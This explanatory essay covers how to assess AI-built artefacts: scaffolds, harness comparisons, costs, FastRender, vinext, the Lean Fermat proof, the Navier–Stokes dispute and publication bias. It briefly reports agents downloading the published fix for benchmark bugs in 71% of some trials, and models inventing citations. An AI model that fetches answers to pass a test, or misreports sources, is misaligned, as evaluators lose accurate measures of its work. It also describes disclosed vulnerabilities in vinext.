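A scaffold can also make several model calls before each action. One example is Triframe, described in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. One call suggests a strategy, several more propose actions in parallel, and others rate the proposals. The software then carries out only the highest-rated action. This helps only if the model recognises good actions more reliably than it produces them, which GPT-4 could not do when it judged its own colourings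 of a network.

Parallel agents can divide the work, as Carlini's did. They also save space in the limited text that a model can consider at once, because an agent that hands a job to a subagent adds only a short report to its own history. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested subagents on writing whole programs. Those with a narrow job, such as comparing a program's behaviour with that of a reference version, helped fairly consistently, but general-purpose ones could make the results worse.

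The remaining method is to use more computation on each problem. Gemini Deep Think, Google DeepMind's system for hard reasoning problems, explores several ideas in parallel, and engineers can set how much computation it uses. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) increased this amount by orders of magnitude on 30 Olympiad-style problems. Accuracy rose substantially before levelling off. The January 2026 version matched the July 2025 version's scores with about a hundredth of the computation, so a large enough computing budget can make an older model look as capable as a newer one.

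### Aletheia's generator, verifier and reviser

Google DeepMind built Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics, on top of Deep Think. It works in ordinary mathematical prose, without a formal proof checker, and has three parts that all call the same Gemini base model:

1. The generator writes a candidate solution.
2. The verifier reads it and reaches one of three verdicts. A correct solution becomes the final output, one with minor faults goes to the reviser, and one with a critical flaw goes back to the generator, which starts again.
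3. The reviser repairs the minor faults and returns the solution to the verifier.

The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. If it reaches the limit, Aletheia can report that it found no solution.

Feng and colleagues found that a model could identify flaws it had missed in its own answers when they separated the finished answer from the reasoning behind it and used a suitable prompt. To explain this, they suggest that training may reward bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to a wrong answer, making it look probable.

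Aletheia scored 93% on the 30 Olympiad-style problems without any tools, more than Deep Think scored with the same base model at any computing budget tested. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it offered solutions to fewer than 60%, but over 82% of those solutions were correct. A graph in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) shows an overall score of roughly 46% on these exercises, compared with about 38% for Deep Think at its best. The scaffold therefore increased the number of correct answers and also left unanswered many exercises that Aletheia would likely have got wrong, which makes the answers it does give more trustworthy.

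Aletheia also uses Google Search and a web browser. Without them, the model often cited papers that did not exist. Internet access alone was not enough to stop this. After extensive training in using the tools, the model seldom invented papers, though it still misquoted real ones. Part of the benefit of search therefore came from training and can't be credited to the scaffold alone. Running Python code added little, which suggests that Gemini already calculated well.

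### What happened without Aletheia's scaffold

Feng and colleagues then ran an ablation. They took 13 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Aletheia had answered correctly, out of 700 that it had tried, and gave them to Deep Think with the same base model. Deep Think solved 8, using about twice as much computation per problem. Sorting the 13 by what Aletheia had done on each gives a more detailed picture:

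| What Aletheia had done | Problems | Deep Think also correct |
|---|---|---|
| Solved all or part of a problem for the first time, as far as anyone knows | 4 | 3 |
| Found a solution that people later discovered in the literature | 4 | 4 |
| Identified a solution already in the literature | 5 | 1 |

Deep Think did almost as well as Aletheia when the task was to find an argument. Four of the five problems Deep Think missed already had published solutions. This suggests that searching the literature accounted for much of Aletheia's advantage, but the ablation replaced the whole scaffold, so it cannot separate the effect of the search tools from that of the verifier.

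Feng and colleagues also repeated the prompts behind five research papers that Aletheia had contributed to. The two systems used similar amounts of computation in total.

| Subject of the paper | Deep Think's result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic volumes | Reproduced the correct answer |
| Eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry | Failed on all three prompts |
| Independence polynomials, which describe systems of particles that repel one another | Solved the first prompt but failed on the second, which mattered far more |
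| A generalisation of Erdős problem 1051 | Essentially succeeded, though the original exchange was too messy to repeat exactly |
| Speed limits for certain decision-making algorithms | Found a satisfactory bound, but a weaker one than Aletheia's |

The eigenweights paper is the one whose mathematics Aletheia produced without human intervention, so the most impressive claim about autonomy also seems to depend most on the scaffold. Two of Deep Think's successes are less informative than they look, because an earlier version had already solved the problems on arithmetic volumes and decision-making algorithms before Aletheia worked on them.

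### The bias in retesting only the successes

The score of 13 to 8 exaggerates Aletheia's lead, because Feng and colleagues tested Deep Think only on the 13 problems that Aletheia had already solved. Deep Think could at best tie. If Aletheia solves each of these problems in 60% of its runs, then a second run on the same 13 would have solved about 8, the same number as Deep Think.

More generally, if a system solves problem *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the share of its successes that it can expect to repeat is

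Σ*pᵢ*² ÷ Σ*pᵢ*,

which is below 1 unless every problem is either certain or impossible. Aletheia's two runs on First Proof show the effect. With one base model it solved four of the ten problems, and with another it solved five, counting one on which the experts disagreed. Only three problems were on both lists. A test made up of either run's successes would have favoured that run.

The comparison also leaves out any problems that Deep Think could solve and Aletheia could not. If there were five such problems among the remaining 687, less than 1%, the two systems would have solved the same number. A fair test would give both systems all 700 problems, or a random sample of them.

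Despite the bias, Deep Think's 8 correct answers show that the base model could solve at least those problems without Aletheia's scaffold. Independent evidence that Aletheia is better comes from the Olympiad-style problems and the PhD-level exercises, where it beat Deep Think on problems that Feng and colleagues had not chosen from Aletheia's successes.

### How much the choice of scaffold matters for 2026 models

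Two runs of the same system can give different results, so a change of scaffold counts as an effect only if it makes a bigger difference than a repeat run does. Liu and Han (2026) made this comparison in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They ran seven models in three scaffolds, or harnesses: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

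On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested in all three harnesses, solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. The choice of harness had a clear effect only for particular pairings of model and harness. On a larger set of tasks, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a long response was cut off. On the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

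Other comparisons gave similar results. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple loop, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, about the same as a coin toss. With GPT-5, Codex did no better than Triframe. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models kept the same ranking across three harnesses on 36 long tasks in AI research and development.

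There is evidence against this too. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports results for 66 combinations of model, harness and task. On a benchmark of command-line work, Claude beat GPT in one harness and lost to it in three others, once by 30 points. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study in which changing the harness moved a model's score on general assistant tasks by up to 28 points. Some gaps of this size may reflect poor connections between harness and benchmark. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

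The type of task probably explains part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues found that elaborate harnesses helped less with bug repair as models improved, but could help stronger models more with open-ended work such as writing a whole program. Adding their own components to mini-SWE-agent raised two strong models' scores on that work by 7.4 and 6.2 points. They had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have increased the harness's effect. Still, building a browser or a compiler is more like writing a whole program than repairing one bug, so Liu and Han's results may understate what a scaffold contributes to a large artefact.

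All these studies compare one working harness with another. They suggest that a capable model with a loop and a command line often gains little from further engineering, but they do not show what the model could do without a loop.

### When a specialised tool does part of the task

Some tools do part of a model's job rather than just helping with it. In early runs, Liu and Han let the agents use the web, and in 71% of trials with the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix for the bug. They discarded those runs. Deciding what to do is harder when the tool is a legitimate part of the work.

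In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code. The main laboratory experiment concerned minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. The announcement acknowledges that specialised models helped supply sequences and select candidates, and Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives more detail. The work was divided as follows:

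| Stage | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Marking where the protein should attach to each of five targets | Researchers |
| Designing its three-dimensional shape | GPT-6.2, by writing code |
| Proposing a sequence of amino acids that would fold into that shape | SolubleMPNN, a specialised model |
| Helping to choose which candidates to make | Other specialised models |
| Testing the candidates | Onava, OpenAI's research partner |

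The models that screened candidates included Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*, a report on a Chinese technology news site. Onava tested 322 proteins, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. Of those 35, 18 were for one target and only 1 was for another.

That rate measures the whole process. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of unscreened designs would bind, and that the screening models keep half of the designs that bind and discard 95% of those that don't. About 9% of the surviving designs would then bind, even though the shapes were no better. A hit rate after screening therefore cannot measure the quality of GPT-6.2's shapes. The same problem affects comparisons with specialised systems. Biohub, which develops ESMFold2, reports hit rates of 36% to 88% for minibinders, but mostly on different targets. OpenAI also notes that such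 rates depend on how strictly researchers screen the designs and on what they count as binding.

A better test would use the same targets, the same screening models and SolubleMPNN, and replace only GPT-6.2's shapes, first with shapes from a specialised model and then with crude ones that any program could generate. If the crude shapes did nearly as well, the other tools would deserve most of the credit.

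OpenAI tested the sequence stage separately. When GPT-6.2 proposed new sequences for known minibinders, 75 of 88 bound to one target, 26 of 42 to another and 8 of 59 to a third. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the models are partly reproducing training data. OpenAI points to a new shape for which the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-6.2 can do individual stages of protein design, but it does not yet show that the model can do the whole job alone. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, says that key stages still need specialised systems.

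### Reading a cost figure

Scaffolds with similar success rates can still differ widely in cost. Liu and Han ran the model GLM-5.3-Flash twice on each of the 45 hard tasks in both Claude Code and OpenCode. The model succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference too small to separate from chance. An attempt cost about 1.95 yuan on average in Claude Code and 0.54 in OpenCode. Including the cost of failed attempts, each success cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode.

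Much of this difference comes from text that the harness sends again and again. Each model call normally includes the standing instructions and the history so far. If the instructions take up *P* tokens (the short pieces of text by which companies charge) and each step adds *d* tokens to the history, then *n* steps require

*nP* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens of input. The second part grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples it. Claude Code's instructions take 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's only 800. With one DeepSeek model, however, mini-SWE-agent needed 141 steps to Claude Code's 104, and it ended up using the most tokens of the three harnesses.

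Waiting can use many tokens for the same reason. An agent with a history of 100,000 tokens that checks 50 times whether a job has finished sends 5 million tokens without making any progress. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* treats turns without action as a burden on the developer too, who has to wait through them. It reports that harnesses with success rates within 8 points of each other differed by up to 40 times in tokens per solved task. Cost is not proportional to token count, though, because companies discount repeated text. The makers of GLM-5.3-Flash charge 29% of the full price for it, and DeepSeek charges about 3%.

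Set-up labour matters most for a one-off project. If engineers spend $30,000 worth of time building a scaffold that produces programs for $1,000 each, the first program costs $31,000, but the average over a hundred is $1,300. The $1,000 figure is reasonable for someone who can reuse the scaffold, but it would mislead anyone who has to build one.

Aletheia used half as much computation as Deep Think on the 13 problems, but it solved all 13. It stops when its verifier approves a solution and otherwise continues to its limit, so it probably used more computation on the problems it failed to solve. Its advantage might shrink or disappear over all 700 problems.

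### Whether to assess the model or the system

Some people care only about the bare model. They argue that a scaffold is ordinary software that anyone can copy or replace, and that giving each model a different scaffold makes it impossible to tell which model is better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reflects this view when it attributes small advantages in companies' published scores to prompts, selection among candidates and extra computation rather than to the models.

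Others reply that the system is the right unit to evaluate, because nobody uses a model without one. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of METR's measurements, objects that METR does not test Claude Code or Codex, though a reply in the comments points out that METR has tested them. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly calls a model's name an incomplete unit of comparison, since the harness helps determine the cost, the delay and how much supervision is needed.

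The harness can also affect whether a system follows rules. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of banking conduct, one Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, and 82.1% when the model had to search for the bank's policy. To find out whether its assistant will comply, a bank has to test it in the configuration it will deploy.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. If *S*(*m*, *h*) is the success rate of model *m* in harness *h*, the questions are:

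| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Is the new model better than the old one? | The change in *S* when only *m* changes, in several harnesses |
| Will this product do the work? | *S* for the product's own model and harness, with its cost |
| What could a determined user achieve? | The highest *S* in any harness that the user could build or buy |

People who assess misuse need to know what determined users could do with a model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of whether an OpenAI model could carry out biological work with tools, including protein design. The testers worked with OpenAI's filters for dangerous biological requests switched off. This let them see more of what someone might do after getting past the filters, though it meant they weren't testing the product the public would use. Nobody can try every harness, so the best result in such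 a test is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

The bare model is also hard to isolate because training can fit a model to a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the records of one harness scored up to 29 points lower when moved to another. In practice, a claim about "the model" has to refer to its performance across a range of harnesses. An artefact comes from only one harness, so it can show that a determined user could produce it, but not how much of the advance is due to a new model.

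## Checking that the artefact works and where its parts came from

Even a full account of the people, scaffold and budget behind a browser shows little about what the AI can do if the browser doesn't run, or if most of it is somebody else's code. A reader can make five checks, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest. The first is to build the artefact from its published source, and the second is to run it on inputs its makers did not choose. The third is to read its list of dependencies, which are ready-made components that other people wrote. The fourth is to compare the rest of the code with earlier work of the same kind. The fifth is to ask what the model's training data held, although outsiders can seldom find out.

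### Whether FastRender would build

Cursor called its AI-written browser FastRender. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin described the agents' week of work as building a web browser "from scratch". Goldman (2026), writing in Fortune, connected the project with a "capabilities overhang", the idea that models can do much more than the products built on them suggest. The project supports that idea only if the browser works and the agents wrote most of it themselves. In the announcement, Lin included a recording of the browser and a link to the code, but gave no build instructions and never explicitly said that the browser worked.

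Two days later, a developer tried to build it. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the compiler stopped with 34 errors. The developer found that none of the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) compiled cleanly and that the project's automated checks were also failing. The post proposed that a browser someone claims to have built should at least compile and display a trivial web page.

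Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied in a forum discussion that the harness could leave the code incomplete for a while before it recovered, and that this had happened when the announcement appeared. He then merged a newer snapshot of the agents' work, which fixed the build. Lin explained the errors in an interview with the programmer Simon Willison. According to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), about 2,000 agents were working at the peak, and making every commit compile would have left them waiting for one another. Lin therefore tolerated a steady rate of small errors, which the agents usually repaired within a few commits.

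This explanation fits the evidence better than it may seem to. The agents made thousands of commits an hour at their peak, so 100 commits could be a few minutes' work. A steady rate of errors can also make a large, nearly finished program fail to compile almost every time someone tries it. If small, unrelated errors come and go, with an average of five present at any moment, the chance of finding none is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. But the explanation does not excuse the announcement, since Cursor could have paused new work, let the agents fix the errors and published the fixed version.

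Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes building the repaired version on 19 January and opening two pages of his own choosing. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was off because one of the agents had disabled the unfinished engine. He found both pages legible and mostly correct, though Google's homepage had unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign, and a quotation mark on his blog appeared several times. FastRender therefore meets embedding-shapes's minimum standard, but two pages are a small sample. If 30 random pages had all displayed properly, it would be reasonable to conclude that the browser fails on fewer than about 10% of pages.

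### The dispute over "from scratch"

Cursor's chief executive made a stronger claim than Lin did. The forum commenter nindalf quotes the executive as describing FastRender as a from-scratch rendering engine with its own HTML parsing, text shaping and JavaScript engine, among other parts. The commenter concluded that it was just Servo, a browser engine that people wrote, "with extra steps", after finding that its dependencies included html5ever and cssparser, which come from Servo, and rquickjs, which connects to an existing JavaScript engine.

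A dependency list doesn't show how much each component does. The following breakdown draws on Lin's replies and another commenter's account in the same forum discussion, and on Lin's interview with Willison.

| Part of the browser | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Breaking HTML into tags and text, matching style rules to elements | Components of Servo |
| Two common layout methods, flexbox and grid | Taffy, an existing library that the agents copied in and modified |
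| Text shaping and drawing | HarfBuzz and Skia, which major browsers also use |
| Running JavaScript | QuickJS as a stopgap, while the agents worked on their own engine |
| The page's internal structure, the order in which styles apply, the other layout methods, painting | The agents |

The executive's claim was wrong about text shaping and at least part of HTML parsing, but the critic was also wrong, because the agents wrote much of the engine. Willison noticed independent evidence of this in the glitches, since a program that merely wrapped a finished engine would have drawn Google's buttons correctly.

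Lin conceded that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, and he began removing those parts. He suggested that "from scratch" might reasonably allow any dependency that other major browsers use. He had never told the agents which dependencies to avoid, so the agents chose almost all of the ones in the project. One agent added QuickJS because it needed a JavaScript engine before the other agents had finished writing theirs. An engineer might well have done the same, and the choice to borrow a part is little evidence of whether the agents could have written it. But because the HTML tokeniser and grid layout were borrowed, FastRender is no evidence that the agents can write them.

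### A browser from one agent in 20,000 lines

The developer who had failed to build FastRender then made a browser with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it took three days and about 20,000 lines of Rust, the language FastRender also uses. The browser has no third-party Rust libraries, though it relies on Windows, macOS and Linux to draw text and images. Willison opened his blog in it and found everything in the right place except for one missing picture. He acknowledged that he had been wrong to assume a browser would take an elaborate system of agents and millions of lines of code.

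Another tester reported worse results in a forum thread that frontpage reproduces. This person tried various other simple sites on an old Windows 10 machine and found the layout chaotic, with links only sometimes blue and only sometimes underlined. The tester thought the browser did unusually well on Willison's blog and the forum's own homepage. Either the operating system or the choice of pages could explain the difference. Willison's screenshot was accurate, but it led this tester to expect too much of the browser on other sites.

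FastRender has perhaps 80 times as many lines as the smaller browser, but it is not 80 times as good. The count itself is uncertain, since Lin gave it as over a million lines, Willison as about 1.6 million and the chief executive as more than 3 million. Agents inflate the count when they duplicate code, leave unused code in place or copy in other people's libraries, while finding a simpler design reduces it. The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, who points out that Servo and another browser, Ladybird, do much more in about a million lines each. Medhurst was still impressed that the agents could manage so much code at all, however poorly. A line count is some evidence of that ability, provided the program still runs.

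It is tempting to conclude that one agent is better than hundreds. But both projects used GPT-5.2, and they differed in almost every other respect:

- A person steered the single agent throughout, while Lin could only start or stop his agents during a run.
- The developer banned outside Rust libraries in advance, and Lin set no such rule.
- Lin was studying how agents coordinate. The developer was trying to match his result with less code.
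- FastRender's agents were also attempting a JavaScript engine, which the smaller browser does not have.

The comparison shows that a basic browser doesn't need a million lines of code, but not how much of the reduction came from the developer's judgement. Someone could test this by giving a lone agent the same rules and no further guidance, or by giving Lin's agents the ban on dependencies.

It is also unclear how much the smaller browser depended on what the model already knew. Lin's agents had copies of the official web standards and often cited them in code comments. The smaller browser's developer supplied the standards too, but as far as the developer could tell, the agent never opened them. It presumably relied on its training, which would have included the code of existing browsers. A commenter in a thread by embedding-shape (2026) praised the code's structure and compared it to a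 lighter version of Blitz, an existing engine. The agent could have remembered Blitz's design or arrived at the same sensible solution independently. When asked to prove that no existing code had leaked into the browser, the developer did not know how.

### Cloudflare's vinext and the flaws its tests missed

Cloudflare's replacement for Next.js, vinext, came with much better evidence that it worked. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner reported over 1,700 small tests and 380 tests in a real browser. The 94% coverage figure measures how much of the Next.js programming interface vinext supported. If a website used ten features picked at random, the chance that vinext supported all ten would be 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. Real websites probably fare better, since popular features tend to be supported first. Faulkner labelled the project experimental and listed what was missing.

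Faulkner was also candid about what people had contributed, although he too used the phrase "from scratch". He spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, set the priorities and regularly corrected its course over more than 800 sessions. The team ported tests directly from Next.js. Vite, an existing tool, handled the difficult work of bundling code for the browser, and he says the project would have failed without a feature supplied by a Vite add-on. The interface of Next.js was "all over the training data". Faulkner thinks the project would have gone much less well if good documentation, thorough tests, Vite or a capable model had been missing. The $1,100 covered only the model's share of the work.

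Security researchers soon found problems that the tests had missed. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) describes an automated audit that produced 45 findings, of which a researcher confirmed 24 by hand and rated four as critical. The most serious one could give one visitor another visitor's login session:

1. A request arrives from Alice, and vinext stores her details in a place that all requests share.
2. Her request pauses while it waits for data.
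3. Bob's request arrives and overwrites her details with his.
4. Alice's request resumes and reads Bob's session.

The tests sent one request at a time, so they could not have triggered this flaw no matter how many there were. Passing tests supports a conclusion only about the kinds of input the tests include.

Another flaw came from decoding web addresses twice. An attacker could ask for /%2561dmin, in which %25 stands for a percent sign. The first decoding gave /%61dmin, which the login check did not recognise as the protected page. The second gave /admin, and vinext served the page without a login. Each layer of the code was correct by itself, but the layers used different versions of the address.

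A third flaw shows that a copied interface can lack the original's safeguards. Next.js does not share stored responses between users when a request carries login details. According to Hacktron, this rule is undocumented because the developers added it after incidents in real use. Claude reproduced the documented behaviour without this rule, so vinext served one user's private data to everyone else.

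Hacktron sells security testing, so it gains from finding dramatic flaws, but it published demonstrations that others can check. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, found some of the same problems, and its chief executive, posting as rauchg, announced seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, but Cloudflare did fix the flaws. A few days later, *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) described another serious flaw, which thousands of agents had found in a 24-hour search. Hacktron says that first versions by human programmers are just as fragile, so the flaws are poor evidence that AI writes less secure code than people do. They do show that 94% coverage did not mean the code was ready.

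The differences between the two frameworks also helped vinext. When researchers disclosed new vulnerabilities in Next.js in May 2026, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the latest vinext had none of them, because its architecture differs. This is useful evidence that the code wasn't copied, since a disguised copy of Next.js would probably have inherited some of its mistakes, as well as the undocumented rule that vinext lacked. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* similarly describes Cloudflare as taking the public interface and rebuilding the behaviour behind it on Vite. Claude wrote most of the new code, following Vercel's design for the framework.

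### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematical proof is a program, and a small core called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A proof that Lean accepts covers every case, whereas software that passes a thousand tests can still fail on the next input.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved placeholders.

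Two small doubts about correctness remain. The theorem that Lean checked might not be the one people had in mind, so Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. Lean's kernel could also contain a bug. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences. The risk of such bugs justifies running a second checker, though it gives little reason to doubt Fermat's theorem.

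None of this shows who worked out the proof, since Lean would accept the same file whether Claude had invented every argument or translated them all from a book. Claude had a published argument to follow. The agents worked from a simplified version, by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, of the proof Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s. Mereja reports that they also reused Mathlib and files from a human project at Imperial College London. Anthropic says the novelty lies in the verification, and contrasts it with AI work on the Riemann hypothesis that produced new mathematics. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls verification "the easier half".

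The formalisation was still hard, because a proof for human readers skips steps that experts find obvious, and Lean needs all of them. Mathematicians had expected it to take years. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng developed with collaborators at Columbia University. It keeps a map of which theorems depend on which. Peng also occasionally gave high-level instructions about which parts to do next. The result is strong evidence that this system can translate and complete a very long argument, but it is not evidence that Claude could have found Wiles's argument.

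An even longer formalisation covers the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing together since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents run by Axiom Math translated it into about 16 million lines of Lean. Staff organised the agents in a loose hierarchy and let them find many of their own tasks, and an in-house expert initially taught them good style.

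Formalising a human text can also require new arguments. If the text is sound, the agents may only have to translate it, but a faulty step won't pass Lean's checks, so someone or something has to find a correct replacement. These repairs look like the rest of the Lean file, so finding them would require comparing the file with the original text. Finding out whether the agents or the staff made them would require a record of the work.

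### The Navier–Stokes dispute

It can be even harder to judge what the AI contributed when there is no published proof to follow. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can ever break down, or "blow up". On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that it can, under a smooth outside force. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the work took 88 hours. There is a dispute over where the approach came from.

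Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on related equations as a personal project. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* gives Buckmaster's account. By 15 August, the pair had proved blow-up under a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and for the Boussinesq system. They checked the proofs in Lean a week later. On 3 September, amid rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that the work was not Anthropic's. Three days later, OpenAI told him it had a proof for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force.

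Buckmaster found the choice of route suspicious because almost nobody else he knew was pursuing it. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. According to The Insider's *Зачем вам разрушать карьеру?*, he was first told that the model had been given the problem with minimal human involvement. He later learned that a whole team had worked on it and had started the models on easier problems, including some on Euler. He says OpenAI acknowledged that it had begun after hearing of his and Alpöge's success. Buckmaster does not accuse OpenAI of theft and says he does not know whether it used his data.

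OpenAI denies having looked at the pair's work. Buckmaster says its staff told him that the model had not searched user data directly, but they did not answer when he asked whether OpenAI could have trained the model on such data. The Insider also quotes a later public statement in which OpenAI says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. The two statements are compatible, because a model can learn from data during training without looking it up afterwards. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* notes that OpenAI trains on individual users' Codex content unless they opt out.

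The similar route is weaker evidence of influence than it first appears. The official problem accepts four kinds of solution, and the two that involve a breakdown both allow an outside force, so anyone seeking the prize that way might consider using one. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also built on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which OpenAI's model could have learned from directly. If an independent team would choose this route with probability *p*, seeing OpenAI choose it can multiply the odds of influence by at most 1/*p*, which is 2 if *p* is one half and 20 if *p* is one in twenty. Experts could estimate *p* better by comparing the two proofs in detail, because two independent teams are much less likely to share a technical trick than a general approach.

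Even without receiving any data, a company that hears someone has solved a problem can conclude that the problem is worth a large computing budget, and a hint about the approach can greatly shorten its search. If that happened here, the model may still have found every step of the proof itself, but the result would be weaker evidence that OpenAI's system could choose the right problem and approach unaided. OpenAI could narrow the possibilities by publishing the instructions it gave the agents, the date when the model's training data ended, and the point in the logs where the approach first appeared. Voss reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, signed a letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification and attribution.

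### Recall, recombination and new work

Training data can contribute to an artefact in different ways. In recall, the model reproduces something it has stored, perhaps with the names changed. In recombination, it combines known parts or methods in an arrangement that did not exist before. New work contains at least one important step that no earlier source supplies. One artefact can include all three, and the boundaries between them are often unclear even to the person who made it.

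JustHTML is an HTML parser written with AI. According to Friendly Bit's *JustHTML*, its developer told the model halfway through to port html5ever, one of the Servo components that FastRender used. The model started with html5ever's structure but wrote much of the code by trial and error against a public test suite, and later rewrites may have removed the structure too. The developer considers it very unclear whether the result is a derived work.

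Several kinds of evidence help, and each has a gap:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A search for matching text or structure | Copying from public sources | Reworded copies and private sources |
| Shared mistakes or oddities | A common source, even after rewording | Copying of work that has no mistakes |
| A repeat of the task with an unusual new requirement | Whether the system can depart from a stored answer | Where the original answer came from |
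| A task whose solution appeared only after training ended | Success that the published solution cannot explain | Earlier drafts and leaks |
| A full record of the run | When an idea appeared, and what the agent had just read | Ideas the model had learned in training |

People usually argue that a piece of work is new because they searched and found no earlier version, but that argument depends on how well they searched. Some of Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems looked new until someone found them in the literature. Private training data is even harder to check, because only the company that trained the model can search it.

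By these standards, vinext and FastRender are both mostly recombination, although FastRender has a large amount of new code within a familiar overall design. The Fermat formalisation supplies many missing details for a known argument. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is new, but people still dispute how much of the approach the model found on its own.

Most human engineering also recombines existing work, and a company that wants a website framework has no reason to care whether the model drew on its training data to build one. Overlap with training data matters when the artefact is used to predict success on other tasks. Claude's training data included years of tutorials and questions about Next.js. Its success with vinext is therefore a fair guide to how it would do with another popular framework, but a poor guide to how it would do with a company's private software, which was not in that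 data.

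## Counting the attempts that were not shown

A working browser that AI agents really wrote may still be the only success in fifty attempts. A success rate is the number of successes divided by all attempts, including those that failed or that nobody published.

Attempts can go unreported at three levels. A team may run a system many times on one task and publish the best run. It may try many tasks and publish the ones that worked. Many teams may also work separately, and only the successful ones have anything to announce. Even if fifty teams each report honestly on whatever they finish, the public record will still consist almost entirely of successes. In medicine this is called publication bias, where trials that find an effect are more likely to be published than trials that find none.

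### How many attempts make a success likely

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* fail. A system that succeeds 2% of the time will produce at least one success in 100 tries about 87% of the time. Someone who sees only that success cannot tell this system from one that nearly always works.

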